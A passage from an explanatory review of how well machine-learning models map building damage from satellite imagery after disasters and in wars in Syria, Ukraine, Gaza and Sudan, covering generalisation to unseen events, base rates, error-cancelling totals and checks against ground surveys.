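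Holding back eight disasters also leaves a model with less training data, so Benson and Ecker ran three further tests that each held out only two or three. On unseen disasters, their own network then averaged 0.60, a fall of 0.13, and Dual-HRNet averaged 0.67, a fall of about 0.05. The true falls may be slightly larger, because one of the held-out events, the Woolsey fire, is probably the Los Angeles fire that Gerard and colleagues found in xBD under two names. If so, the models had already trained on part of it.

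Chen and colleagues repeated the test with radar, running seven models on each of BRIGHT's 14 events without any training images from that event. The mean IoU, averaged over events, was 34–39%, compared with 48–52% when the models had trained on the same events. Background again raises the mean, so the fall is larger for the building classes. If background scored about 95%, the best model's average over the three building classes fell from about 37% to about 21%. That model's mean IoU was 28% on one unseen event and 60% on another.

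*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* describes the largest recent test, the 2026 contest on BRIGHT. In the first phase, teams could submit up to 20 results a day on hidden images from the same disasters as the training data. The final phase used two disasters from 2025 that were not in the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica, and 46 teams took part.

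The contest scored models by mean average precision. Average precision for one damage level is a model's precision averaged as recall rises, with its findings added from most to least confident. A finding counts as correct only if its outline matches the true one closely enough. The organisers averaged the result over ten thresholds for how close the match had to be and over three damage levels, so a score of 0.18 doesn't mean that a model found 18% of the buildings.

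Every team with a ranked score in both phases did worse on the unseen disasters. The leader of the first phase fell from 0.513 to 0.069, and the organisers' own simple model fell from 0.184 to 0.021. The eventual winner scored 0.182 in the second phase and the runner-up 0.181. The rank correlation between the two phases was 0.35, where 1 would mean the teams stayed in the same order and about 0 would be expected if the order had been reshuffled at random.

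The base rate of each damage level changed between the contest's disasters. In the BRIGHT test scenes that Guo and colleagues used, 90% of buildings were intact, but in the California scene 65% were destroyed, and in the Jamaica scenes 55% were damaged but standing. Teams had found "damaged" the hardest level during development, but on the unseen disasters all the leading teams scored highest on it, and scores for "intact" fell to around 0.1. The difficulty of a level therefore depends on the disaster, and a user can't rely on a weakness reported on one disaster to predict weaknesses on the next.

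The contest results exaggerate the problem in some ways and understate it in others. Teams had twenty attempts a day, which let them tune their models to one fixed set of images, so some of the collapse reflects inflated first-phase scores. The test also covered only two disasters, which differed from the training data in sensor and season as well as location. But the organisers had already aligned the optical and radar images, which responders would have to do themselves under time pressure. When Chen and colleagues tried four automatic alignment methods on one scene from Japan, two failed and the other two left errors of 9 to 10 m, about the width of a house.

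Models that detect vehicles and aircraft have the same problem. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (2025) describes substantial drops in performance on images that differ from the training data, and it focuses on differences between places.

### Which parts of the world the data cover

The benchmarks cover the world unevenly. *On Transfer Learning for Building Damage Assessment from Satellite Imagery* (Bouchard, Rancourt and colleagues, 2022) lists 18 of xBD's disasters. Of these, eleven struck the United States, none struck Africa, and only one is labelled "earthquake". BRIGHT is more varied and includes events in Equatorial Guinea, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Morocco and Libya, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all its events are near or north of the equator.

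Thin coverage makes lower accuracy likely but doesn't show how much lower. The BRIGHT scores for individual events allow a crude comparison. For models that had trained on these events, mean IoU was 59–63% for the eruption near Goma in the Congo and 56–67% for the flood in Derna, Libya, among the highest scores. It was only 42–44% for the Moroccan earthquake and 39–41% for the explosion in Bata, Equatorial Guinea. Scores were similarly low, at 36–46%, for the 2024 earthquake in Noto, Japan. The kind of disaster seems to matter more than the continent, but fourteen events are too few to separate the two effects. These scores also don't measure accuracy in an African town that is missing from the training data.

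### How well the remedies work

More training data from more places may help. The gaps that Benson and Ecker measured shrank when they trained on more disasters, although the test disasters changed as well. Training on similar disasters may matter more than training on a wide variety. Benson and Ecker cite work by Valentijn and colleagues in which models trained only on wind disasters, or only on water disasters, did better on new disasters of the same type.

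Networks are also very good at learning the quirks of an image collection, even a varied one. Cioppa and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network identified which of three large photo collections an image came from with 85% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. Satellite collections have their own quirks, because each sensor and viewing angle leaves traces in the picture.

**Local labels.** Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a few labelled examples from the new place. The Rolling Fork team instead trained a model solely on 153 local examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on just one labelled pair of images and used a second pair to choose the best version of each model. Average mean IoU rose from 34–39% to 38–43%. One model's score rose from 32% to 51% on one event, while another model's fell from 35% to 29% on a different event.

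Bouchard and colleagues give scores for each of the 18 disasters without and with fine-tuning, counting minor damage as no damage:

| Disaster | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Michael, United States | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Sunda tsunami, Indonesia | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Floods in Nepal | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Hurricane Harvey, United States | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Santa Rosa fire, United States | 0.92 | 0.92 |
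| Joplin tornado, United States | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Earthquake in Mexico | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Fourteen of the 18 scores rose and four fell slightly. The gains were mostly for disasters where the model had done badly, but fine-tuning did not help with all of those. It made almost no difference for the Mexican earthquake, perhaps because there were too few damaged buildings to learn from. Resemblance to other disasters on the list does not guarantee a good score. The model scored 0.09 on Hurricane Michael before it had local examples, even though the list contains three other hurricanes, two of them in the United States.

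**Adaptation without labels.** Other methods adapt a model using only the new images. A network rescales its internal signals with averages stored during training, and one simple method recalculates those averages on the new images. Benson and Ecker combined this with averaging the network's settings over the last rounds of training. On the eight unseen disasters, their own network's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 and Dual-HRNet's from 0.61 to 0.68. The gains were much smaller when the models were trained on more disasters.

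More elaborate methods have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues tried five on one BRIGHT model, and the effect on mean IoU ranged from a gain of 0.7 percentage points to a loss of 2.4. The winner of the 2026 contest achieved a larger gain, raising its score from 0.110 to 0.182. Its system first identified the type of disaster and then adjusted its thresholds to match. For a wildfire, it lowered the threshold for "destroyed" and raised the one for "damaged", since fires tend to burn houses down completely. It then ran on the unlabelled test images, kept the confident predictions that fitted the type of disaster, and trained on these as if they were correct labels. Finally, it combined the results of three models.

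It was the only ranked entry to score above 0.1 on the California wildfire, which suggests that adjusting to the expected damage helped. But the published steps don't show how much of the result came from the adjustment and how much from merging three models. Training a model on its own answers can also reinforce its mistakes. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* acknowledges this risk but does not measure it. The rule about wildfires has no obvious equivalent in war, where one district may be flattened and the next hit by a single missile.

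**Changes to the model.** *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) adds three parts to MambaBDA. One gives rare damage levels more weight in training, another suppresses irrelevant surroundings, and the third shifts features of the earlier image to line up with the later one. These additions improved performance by 0.8–5% on familiar data and by up to 27% on unseen disasters. The 27% is a best case, but the contrast shows that testing only on familiar disasters can make a useful improvement look trivial.

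Foundation models are large networks that learn general features from huge collections of mostly unlabelled images, so researchers can adapt them to a task with fewer labels. Cioppa and colleagues review only modest evidence that these models do well in unfamiliar places, where they ought to be useful. In a comparison of eight training approaches on xBD, the best damage score was 0.78, below the 0.82 that the specialised MambaBDA had reached. In another comparison, from 2024, a simple conventional network beat two well-known foundation models at detecting buildings.

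The clearer benefit of general training is that models need fewer labelled images. Prithvi, a model from NASA and IBM, mapped floods less than one percentage point better with this training, but it needed about half as many labelled images to reach a comparable result. That could matter in the first days of a crisis, although the benefit may not hold when only a handful of labels are available. With one labelled example per class, AlphaEarth, from Google DeepMind, clearly beat the alternatives in only 5 of 15 tests, and its 10 m pixels are too coarse for most houses. None of these results directly measures the performance gap between world regions. Cioppa and colleagues conclude that handling unseen events and regions remains an open problem.

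### Choosing a model on the first day

Someone choosing between models on the first day of a crisis wants to know how accurate each will be in the affected town, but Cioppa and colleagues argue that nobody can predict this. They first point out that models may rank differently on new data than on the test data. They cite Dehghani and colleagues, who describe a "benchmark lottery" in which a method can come out ahead for reasons other than being better. They also cite work by Piérard, a co-author of the survey, which tried to predict how methods would rank in unseen settings and found the problem far from solved. Predicting the score itself is even harder, because it also depends on how common damage turns out to be.

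The 2026 contest and the two models that Benson and Ecker compared support this view, but the BRIGHT experiments fit it less well. The averages that Chen and colleagues published give a rank correlation of about 0.75 between their seven models' performance on familiar and unseen events. However, averaging over 14 events removes much of the effect of luck, and a responder faces only one event.

Tests on disasters held out of training can warn developers that a model may do worse in new places. When the runner-up in the 2026 contest ran such a test during development, its score fell from 0.267 to 0.148, not far from its final score of 0.181. Useful estimates therefore seem possible, but a developer can't honestly guarantee a score for the next town.

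Even choosing between versions of the same model is difficult. Developers save a model at several points in training and keep the version that scores best on a set of labelled images. Chen and colleagues found that when those images came from old disasters, the chosen version often performed much worse on the new event than the best saved version. A few labels from the new event reduced the gap but did not close it.

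Separate results for each held-out disaster are more useful to decision-makers than an average, and the worst result deserves the most attention. A map with little damage marked is weak evidence that a town escaped, as İslahiye shows. Cioppa and colleagues suggest keeping several methods ready and choosing among them by location, for instance by using maps of earthquake faults to predict the type of housing, but they do not test this.

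The most direct safeguard is to compare the map with a sample of local buildings that people have judged by eye, but a small random sample gives an imprecise estimate of recall when damage is rare. In İslahiye, 100 buildings picked at random would have included about three destroyed ones. A model that found all three could still have a recall as low as 37%, and one that missed all three could have a recall as high as 63%. A sample with fifty destroyed buildings would narrow the uncertainty to about 14 percentage points either way. The quickest way to find fifty is to look in the worst-hit streets, but the model detects destroyed buildings more easily when their neighbours are also ruined, so the measured recall would probably be too high for ruins that stand alone.

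## Studies of war zones: Syria, Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan

War damages buildings a few at a time, over months or years and across a whole country. Software that monitors a war therefore has to examine the same intact buildings repeatedly, and every new image is another chance of a false alarm. An earthquake does most of its damage in a minute, so one good image taken afterwards can show much of it. Labels from war zones are also scarce. Most of the studies in this section rely on labels from UNOSAT, which analysts usually make without checking on the ground.

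### Rare damage and repeated images

In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space Using Machine Learning* (2021), Mueller, Groeger and colleagues extended the Aleppo method to six Syrian cities. They used optical images from 2011 to 2017, with pixels of about 0.5 m, to classify square patches of ground about 32 m wide. A patch counted as destroyed if UNOSAT had marked at least one destroyed building in it. They left out buildings with moderate or severe damage because this was not always clearly visible. Only 2.3% of the labelled patches were destroyed.

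UNOSAT had labelled each city on two to four dates, but the team had 64 wartime images. To label the other images, they assumed that nobody rebuilt during the war, so a building destroyed in 2014 was still destroyed in 2015, and one intact in 2015 had also been intact in 2014. They describe these assumptions as strong. If a building was intact on one date and destroyed on the next, they dropped the examples in between because the correct label was unknown. This gave them nearly 2.3 million labelled examples, about 51,000 of which showed destruction.

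The classification has two stages. A neural network first compares each patch with the same patch before the war and scores it. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, then combines that score with the scores of surrounding patches and the same patch's scores from two earlier and two later dates. Using several dates helps distinguish rubble, which usually remains from one image to the next, from shadows that may look like rubble in a single image.

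The table gives average precision, on which random guessing would score roughly the share of patches destroyed.

| City | Patches destroyed | Network alone | With surroundings | With surroundings and other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daraa | 1.0% | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| Aleppo | 1.8% | 16% | 17% | 36% |
| Raqqa | 2.0% | 13% | 17% | 32% |
| Deir ez-Zor | 2.9% | 11% | 12% | 22% |
| Hama | 3.7% | 55% | 65% | 68% |
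| Homs | 8.3% | 26% | 35% | 55% |
| All six | 2.3% | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The network alone scored 86% on a test with equal numbers of destroyed and intact patches. Its score fell to 25% solely because of the switch to the real proportions. Adding data from other dates then raised the score more than adding data from the surrounding area did in every city except Hama. Data from the surrounding area helped most in Hama and Homs, where destruction was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods.

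At one threshold, the full method found half of the destroyed patches and wrongly marked 2.5% of the others as destroyed. With 2.3% of patches destroyed, about two in three marked patches would be false alarms.

Even these figures are somewhat favourable. The test patches came from the same cities and images as the training patches, so they don't show how well the method would work in a seventh city. The second stage also uses later images, which wouldn't yet be available to someone who wants to know what happened this week. Mueller and colleagues suggest the method could work close to real time, but a user would have to wait for two more images to get the full benefit.

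Two further checks used evidence other than UNOSAT's labels. In the Ramouse district of Aleppo, which UNOSAT had left out because its buildings were not civilian, the model marked almost nothing in June 2016 and extensive destruction in September, after heavy attacks. The team also matched the scores to 731 bombings from a public database of reported events. After a reported bombing, the patch's score rose by 37% of its usual level. These results suggest that the method detects the time and place of attacks on average, but they don't show that it is right about any given patch.

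The team estimates that labelling all their images by hand would have cost about $200,000. They recommend using the model to select places for people to check, especially where less than 1% of a city is destroyed.

### From radar echoes to a damage probability

Sharp optical images of a whole country at war are too expensive for most aid agencies. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine*, by Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, instead uses free Sentinel-1 radar images, in which each pixel covers 10 m by 10 m. The tool looks for a lasting change in a pixel's radar echo and makes little use of the echo on any single day.

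For each pixel, the tool takes two series of radar echo strengths, one from the year starting in February 2020, well before the full-scale invasion, and one from a later three-month period. The satellite records each series in two polarisations (orientations of the radar wave), and the tool reduces each recording to seven statistics, such as the average, the maximum and how much the values vary, which makes 28 numbers in all. A random forest of 50 trees turns these into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely war damage is. It learned from places that UNOSAT had marked as destroyed or severely damaged, using their echoes from before the invasion as examples of no damage.

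The satellite passes over a place on two to four tracks, each with its own viewing angle. The tool scores each track separately and averages the scores, then averages the pixel scores within a building's footprint. A building counts as damaged if its score reaches the threshold in any of the eight quarters after the invasion and in none of the four quarters before it.

Dietrich and colleagues trained the model on four areas and tested it on fourteen others:

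| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Undamaged cases wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 67% | 22% |
| 0.655 | 47% | 90% | 2.7% |

The national map used the higher threshold because it gave 90% precision in the test. But the undamaged test cases were the same places as the damaged ones, observed before the invasion, and the published rates imply that about 35% of test cases were damaged. If 2% of buildings were damaged, precision would be about 26% at the same recall and false alarm rate.

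The national map marks more than 400,000 buildings, or 2.7% of the 15 million with a footprint above 50 m². The false alarm rate in the test was also 2.7%, so false alarms at that rate could account for the entire total. The map's actual false alarm rate is probably lower, because averaging over a footprint smooths out stray pixels and the tool drops buildings that had already triggered an alarm before the invasion. However, each building could trigger a false alarm in any of eight quarters, which raises the rate. The test does not show the net effect of these differences.

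The map also clearly reflects war damage. It marks 43% of buildings as damaged in the municipality of Bakhmut, 29% in Marinka and 25% in Popasna, all places with long and heavy fighting. Dietrich and colleagues also compared the regional pattern with the World Bank's estimates of damage costs. The two agreed fairly well near the front, but the tool found considerably more damage far from it. They conclude that most of the detections there are construction and other peacetime changes, which the model can't distinguish from war damage.

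They state that the method "cannot confirm damage to an individual building", and their results show several reasons why. A building of 50 m² covers half a pixel, so much of the echo comes from whatever stands next to it. After a building is destroyed, its echo may become stronger, become weaker or hardly change, and two tracks can show opposite effects. The building footprints include demolished houses, shipping containers, boats and aircraft. The test also took the highest score within a square of nine pixels around each label, so a hit could come from the building next door.

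Other radar methods use coherence, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely two radar images of the same spot match. It depends on both the strength of the returning wave and its phase (the point it has reached in its cycle). Sentinel-1's waves are about 5.5 cm long, so coherence can reveal changes far smaller than a pixel. Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are generally more accurate, but they did not use coherence because their free computing platform could not process the necessary data.

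In *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, Racek, Zhang and colleagues calculate coherence between images taken 12 days apart. They estimate how much each pixel's coherence normally varies, then calculate a p-value, the probability that a drop at least as large as the latest one would occur by chance. For example, if a pixel's coherence normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.08 and falls by 0.24 more than expected, the drop is three standard deviations, and the p-value is about 0.001 under a normal distribution.

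This method needs no damage labels and only one image after an attack, but a low p-value is not the same as a high probability of destruction. Of the study's about 860,000 building pixels in Gaza, around 1,200 would show a drop in coherence of that size in each 12-day period even if nothing had happened. Snow, floods and building repairs can also lower coherence.

The two methods can disagree about a building with damage in one corner. Racek and colleagues combine the pixels' p-values with a harmonic mean, which is dominated by the smallest value. Three equally weighted pixels with p-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.003 for the building, so one badly damaged corner is enough to mark it. The Ukrainian tool uses an ordinary average. Pixel scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.57, which is below the threshold of 0.655, so the tool does not mark the building.

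The best-known damage figures from Gaza also rely on coherence. Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025), in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*, argue that a long and shifting war requires continual monitoring, whereas earlier radar studies of disasters compared two dates. They first establish how stable each place normally is, then look for sudden and lasting changes. Large buildings and hard roads give some of the clearest signals. According to Scientific American, more than 120 news articles cited their analysis, which found that over half of the buildings in northern Gaza might have been damaged or destroyed by mid-November 2023.

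The two researchers also compare their results with photographs and videos from journalists and social media. Oregon State University's *Shaping maps into narratives* reports that this sometimes disproves suspected damage. Such checks can correct the map at places that somebody photographed or filmed, but they give no error rate for the rest. *InSAR+* (Barthelme, Scher and colleagues, 2026) presents a follow-up project that aims to identify limits that depend on the site, the sensor and the kind of damage in Gaza.

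### Carrying disaster models into war

Labeled examples of war damage are scarce, so researchers would like to train models on disasters and use them in wars. Mueller and colleagues suggest training a network on natural disasters and then refining it on war damage, but they did not test this. The seven BRIGHT models did poorly on the Ukrainian scenes, as described earlier.

Racek and colleagues ran a small test of their method, which needs no training but requires someone to choose the p-value at which a building counts as destroyed. They chose it for the August 2020 port explosion in Beirut, then applied it to central Mariupol, where they had UNOSAT labels for 93 destroyed buildings. They took intact examples from periods before and after the explosion in Beirut and before the invasion in Mariupol, using enough of them that about 1% of all cases were destroyed buildings.

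| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Beirut | 96% | 86% |
| Mariupol, with the Beirut threshold | 43% | 80% |
| Mariupol, with its own best threshold | 62% | 69% |

Adjusting the threshold recovered part of the lost recall but lowered precision somewhat. The rest of the difference is probably due to the buildings, since the Beirut test had only 22 destroyed ones, mostly large port structures that are easy to see by radar. Someone following a new war would have no labels for finding the best threshold, so the middle row is the better guide to the results they would get.

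In *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025) trained a network on 233 scenes of floods, burn scars and other disasters, then used it to find fires in Sudan's civil war. The network learned to compress an image tile into 128 numbers. To look for a fire, the team compressed the same tile from before and after an attack and measured how far apart the two sets of numbers were. The commercial images had 3 m pixels, and each tile was 32 pixels (96 m) wide.

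The team tested the method at five sites where other sources had already reported fires. At least three analysts labelled each scene, and they agreed more than 90% of the time before settling their differences. Fire had affected less than a tenth of each scene. The team compared the network with three conventional methods, which look for change directly in the pixel values. The strongest, IR-MAD, uses statistics to search for pixels that have changed differently from the rest of the scene.

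| Site | Network: precision | Network: recall | IR-MAD: precision | IR-MAD: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandahar Market, Omdurman | 68% | 75% | 66% | 59% |
| El Fasher | 62% | 66% | 56% | 50% |
| Muqrin | 79% | 82% | 64% | 70% |
| Jaranga | 60% | 64% | 54% | 48% |
| Sarafaya | 80% | 83% | 72% | 66% |

The network did better at every site, including on a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold. Training on disasters can therefore work for war fires, perhaps because burnt ground looks similar whatever started the fire. Most false alarms came from older burn scars and from debris that looked charred. Most of the missed fires were too small for 3 m pixels. Adding colour bands or earlier images helped only a little, and made the results slightly worse in El Fasher.

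The evidence is thin, though. The five sites cover about 19 km², or some 2,000 tiles, of which fewer than 200 had burned. Atwal and colleagues also selected incidents that had a cloud-free image within 24 hours. Their claim to deliver results 24 to 30 hours after an image is taken assumes good conditions, and they did not test it in worse ones.

The choice of sites matters even more for anyone searching for unreported attacks. If a tenth of Jaranga's tiles had burned, the published figures would imply a false alarm rate of nearly 5%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 75 would be real in a wider search where one tile in a thousand was burning. Atwal and colleagues intend the system for verifying reported incidents, and their tests support that use much better than an open search. They also do not try to establish who or what started a fire.

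### Craters, farmland and camps

The base rate problem can also arise when most of the images show damage. Sumyk, Kosovan and Voitsitska (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine*, trained a model to tell shelled farmland from intact farmland around Bakhmut. They had 600 patches of optical imagery at 0.5 m per pixel. Volunteers marked the craters, and researchers reviewed the marks. A patch counted as bombed if it contained a visible crater or a large enough part of one, and 85% of the patches did.

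A model trained on the real images was 84% accurate, but labelling every test patch as bombed would have been 83% accurate. The model recognised only 41% of the intact patches. The team then used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce 334 artificial pictures of intact fields for training. Tested only on real images, the new model was 88% accurate and recognised 69% of the intact patches. The test contained just 22 intact patches, so the new model recognised about six more than the first.

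The new model still missed 7% of the 108 bombed patches in the test, so about eight of the roughly 23 patches it classified as intact had visible craters. In a region with little shelling, a much smaller share of the patches classified as intact would have craters, but most of those marked as bombed would be false alarms. If 5% of patches were cratered, only about one in seven of those marked as bombed would have craters.

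Sumyk and colleagues state that the system cannot determine whether a field is safe. Better accuracy would not remove this limit, because an unexploded shell or mine may leave nothing visible from above. Farmers therefore cannot use a map of craters to decide where to plough, though it can help a clearance team decide where to look first.

In *Changes in Gaza*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) look for six kinds of change at once, including damage to farmland and the appearance of new camps. Their dataset has 922 pairs of optical images from 2023 and 2024, with 3.2 m pixels. They labelled and scored every pixel separately, so the results apply to areas of ground rather than whole buildings.

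| Change | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Building damage | 99% | 75% |
| Greenhouse damage | 89% | 70% |
| Farmland damage | 99% | 29% |
| New building | 74% | 59% |
| New camp | 70% | 44% |
| New greenhouse | 86% | 88% |

The 99% precision for building damage is far higher than any in the Syrian study, but the tests differ in ways that favour the Gaza model. Building damage was common in the Gaza test images, covering about 17% of the pixels if the reported accuracy counts all of them. Zheng and colleagues also split the image pairs at random, so training and test images came from the same towns. They reported scores for the version of the model that did best on the test images, which makes those scores somewhat too high.

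The model missed 71% of the damaged farmland and more than half of the area of new camps, so an aid agency relying on its map would underestimate both the loss of food production and the number of places where displaced people were living.

### When errors cancel in a total

A map can give the right number of destroyed buildings while being wrong about many of them. The number of buildings correctly marked equals recall times the true total, and it also equals precision times the number marked. It follows that:

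number marked ÷ true number = recall ÷ precision

The total is right whenever there are as many misses as false alarms. Recall and precision are then equal, but both could be 95% or both could be 60%.

In a hypothetical city of 10,000 buildings, 1,000 are destroyed. A model finds 60% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly marks 4.4% of the intact ones as destroyed. The table shows the results for the whole city, for two districts of 5,000 buildings each, and for the city a year later, when 4,000 buildings are destroyed.

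| | Whole city | District at the front | District at the rear | Whole city a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Found | 600 | 540 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Wrongly marked | 400 | 182 | 218 | 267 |
| Marked in all | 1,000 | 722 | 278 | 2,667 |

The first city total is exactly right, but only because the 400 intact buildings marked as destroyed offset the 400 destroyed buildings that were missed. The total for the front district is a fifth too low, and the total for the rear district is nearly three times the true number. An agency that allocated aid using these figures would send too much to the rear district. A year later, the city total is a third too low because there are many more destroyed buildings to miss and fewer intact ones to mark by mistake.

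Both patterns appear in the war studies. The excess damage that the Ukrainian tool found far from the front resembles the rear district. In Gaza, Racek and colleagues compared the share of buildings they counted as destroyed with UNOSAT's share on the nearest available dates:

| UNOSAT's date | UNOSAT | Radar method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2023 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 11 November 2023 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
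| 26 November 2023 | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| 7 January 2024 | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| 29 February 2024 | 14.3% | 10.3% |
| 1 April 2024 | 15.4% | 10.7% |

The radar total almost matched UNOSAT's in late November but was 31% lower by April, so the November match is poor evidence that the method had identified the right buildings. Racek and colleagues did not compare individual buildings in Gaza with UNOSAT's labels, whose coordinates they found imprecise. They attribute their lower totals to a cautious threshold. Before the war, the method wrongly marked only about 36 of Gaza's 173,000 buildings in each 12-day period, so there were probably too few false alarms to offset the buildings it missed. Racek and colleagues advise against using the method to find a few destroyed buildings scattered over a wide area.

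Totals can also be far too high when damage is rare. In the 2020 version of the Syrian study, Mueller and colleagues listed how many patches the model had marked as destroyed at the end of each city's series. The total for Aleppo was 12,585, about 13% of the city's patches, although less than a year earlier UNOSAT had found destroyed buildings in only 2.8%. Fighting in late 2016 explains some of the difference, and the model may have marked buildings that were damaged but still standing. False alarms probably account for much of the rest. Mueller and colleagues nevertheless used such totals to compare cities and concluded that Homs had suffered more destruction than Aleppo.

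If the error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct a total:

true share = (share marked − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

In the rear district above, 5.56% of buildings are marked. Subtracting the false alarm rate of 4.44% and dividing by 0.556 gives 2%, or 100 buildings, which is correct. But where damage is rare, the result is very sensitive to the assumed false alarm rate. Assuming a rate of 5% would give about 50 buildings, half the true number. Error rates also vary from place to place, so the correction needs a local sample labelled by people.

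No such correction can show which buildings are destroyed. The Ukrainian tool marks 126 medical buildings as damaged, 3.6% of those it could identify as medical from a public map. A false alarm rate of only 1% would account for about 35 of the 126, so an investigator needs a sharp image, a photograph or a witness for each building before alleging an attack on a hospital or clinic.

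## Checking against the ground and against other observers

Almost every accuracy figure given so far compares a model's output with labels that people made by looking at images from above. The figures therefore measure agreement with those people, who may have misjudged the building. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 collections of drone and satellite images for training damage models, including xBD and BRIGHT. All 11 take their labels from images alone.

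The same is true of most working systems. In Black River, Jamaica, HASTE had an estimated recall of 96% and a precision of 82%, but the reference labels came from people examining the same kind of imagery. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that such figures measure agreement with an expert's reading of the scene, except in Rolling Fork, where the Red Cross assessed damage on site.

### What the view from above leaves out

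The damage scales used on the ground are meant for inspectors who can walk around the building. One American hurricane scale covers the roof, the windows and the structure of the walls, but Gupta and colleagues note that windows and walls are hard to judge from a satellite image. Damage inside is often invisible from above, and official records may not capture it either. *Benchmark Dataset for Automatic Damaged Building Detection from Post-Hurricane Remotely Sensed Imagery* (Chen, Escay and colleagues, 2018) used FEMA's damage records for Hurricane Harvey as ground truth, but FEMA had estimated that damage from flood maps and had not confirmed all of it on site.

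Collapse can also be hard to see. In a soft-storey collapse, a weak or open ground floor gives way and the floors above drop onto it more or less whole, so the roof keeps its outline but sits lower. EEFIT, a British team of earthquake engineers, found many such collapses on one street in Port-au-Prince after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, and nearly missed one even from the ground. The engineers graded 23 of the 41 buildings they inspected there as destroyed, while volunteers working from vertical aerial photographs had given that grade to three. Comparing roof heights from before and after the earthquake would reveal these collapses, but the earlier measurements often don't exist.

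### The same buildings from a drone

Manzini and colleagues compared satellite and drone labels for 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were hit by Ian. The satellite images had pixels of 30 to 80 cm and the drone images 2 to 5 cm. Both sets of labels used the xBD damage scale and the same building outlines. The people who labelled the satellite images never saw the drone images. Reviewers checked their labels building by building and changed about 24% of them.

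Each building appeared in two satellite images on average. When the team used the image closest in date to the drone flight, the satellite and drone labels differed for 32% of buildings. Even when the team chose whichever satellite image agreed with the drone label, if there was one, the labels differed for 29%.

People saw less damage in the satellite images than in the drone images. The satellite labels had at least a fifth more buildings in the "no damage" class and fewer than half as many with major damage. For every building labeled with major damage in both views, about 2.4 others had major damage in the drone view but a lower level in the satellite view. The number of destroyed buildings was nearly the same in both.

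Two satellite images of the same building received different labels only 7.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the labels were right, because satellite images all miss much the same things. The reviewers also looked at all the satellite images of a building together, which probably made the labels more alike.

The drone labels may also be wrong, since nobody compared them with inspections on the ground. After Hurricane Laura, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images in place of site visits. According to a National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite, people mislabelled the damage, and owners lost houses that could have been repaired. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

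Manzini and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Developers should test a model against labels that suit its intended use, and explain that use to decision-makers.
- They should design and assess the software together with the people who will act on its output.
- Models should express how much labels vary between views, instead of returning a single label from a single view.
- Decision-makers should know that an inspector on the ground may reach a different answer.

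The third recommendation needs buildings labelled from several views, and the team's own collection covers only three American hurricanes.

### Engineers on the ground in Haiti

EEFIT graded 142 buildings in Port-au-Prince on a European scale from 1 (slight damage at most) to 5 (destroyed). It then compared its grades with two sets that people had assigned from aerial photographs, one from vertical photographs and the other from oblique photographs, which show some of the walls. In the table, "missed" means that the people using the photographs did not give a building the same grade as EEFIT. Of the buildings they gave a particular grade, "false" is the share that EEFIT graded differently.

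| Grade | Vertical: missed | Vertical: false | Oblique: missed | Oblique: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, moderate | not graded | not graded | 93% | 85% |
| 3, substantial to heavy | not graded | not graded | 93% | 89% |
| 4, very heavy | 100% | 100% | 81% | 75% |
| 5, destroyed | 74% | 17% | 42% | 8% |

Buildings marked as destroyed usually were destroyed, but the lack of a mark was weak evidence that a building had escaped serious damage. Of the 121 buildings with no visible damage in the vertical photographs, 38 were in the two worst grades. EEFIT credits the oblique photographs with finding 67% of the buildings in those grades, but that figure includes seven false alarms. The correct figure is 29 out of 54, or 54%.

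The 142 buildings were not a representative sample, and soft-storey collapses on one street account for many of the misses. Lemoine, Corbane and colleagues (2013), in *Intercomparison and validation of building damage assessments*, used much larger surveys to check a map of more than 300,000 buildings. UNOSAT, the World Bank and the European Commission's research centre had made the map by eye from aerial photographs with 15 cm pixels. Field teams visited randomly chosen squares of the city, and the researchers could match 4,329 of the surveyed buildings to the map. The map had the right grade for 73% of these, counting everything below grade 4 as one class, but for only 30% of those with grade 4 damage.

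The map's total was much more accurate. It showed almost 40,000 buildings with very heavy damage or worse, and a house-to-house survey by Haiti's public works ministry counted 37,914. But the two counts matched in only 53% of squares 50 m wide. The map had too many damaged buildings in 21% of the squares and too few in 25%, so the errors largely cancelled out, as they can in totals of war damage. The repair bill estimated from the map was about 7% higher than the one estimated from the survey. That is close enough for a donor conference, one of the map's purposes, but the map was unreliable for individual streets.

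Lemoine and colleagues found that two satellite maps of the same earthquake showed only about an eighth of the heavy damage on the aerial map. OpenStreetMap volunteers made one and the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the other, both from images with 0.5 m pixels. Today's best commercial images are sharper, at 0.3 m, so the gap may now be smaller.

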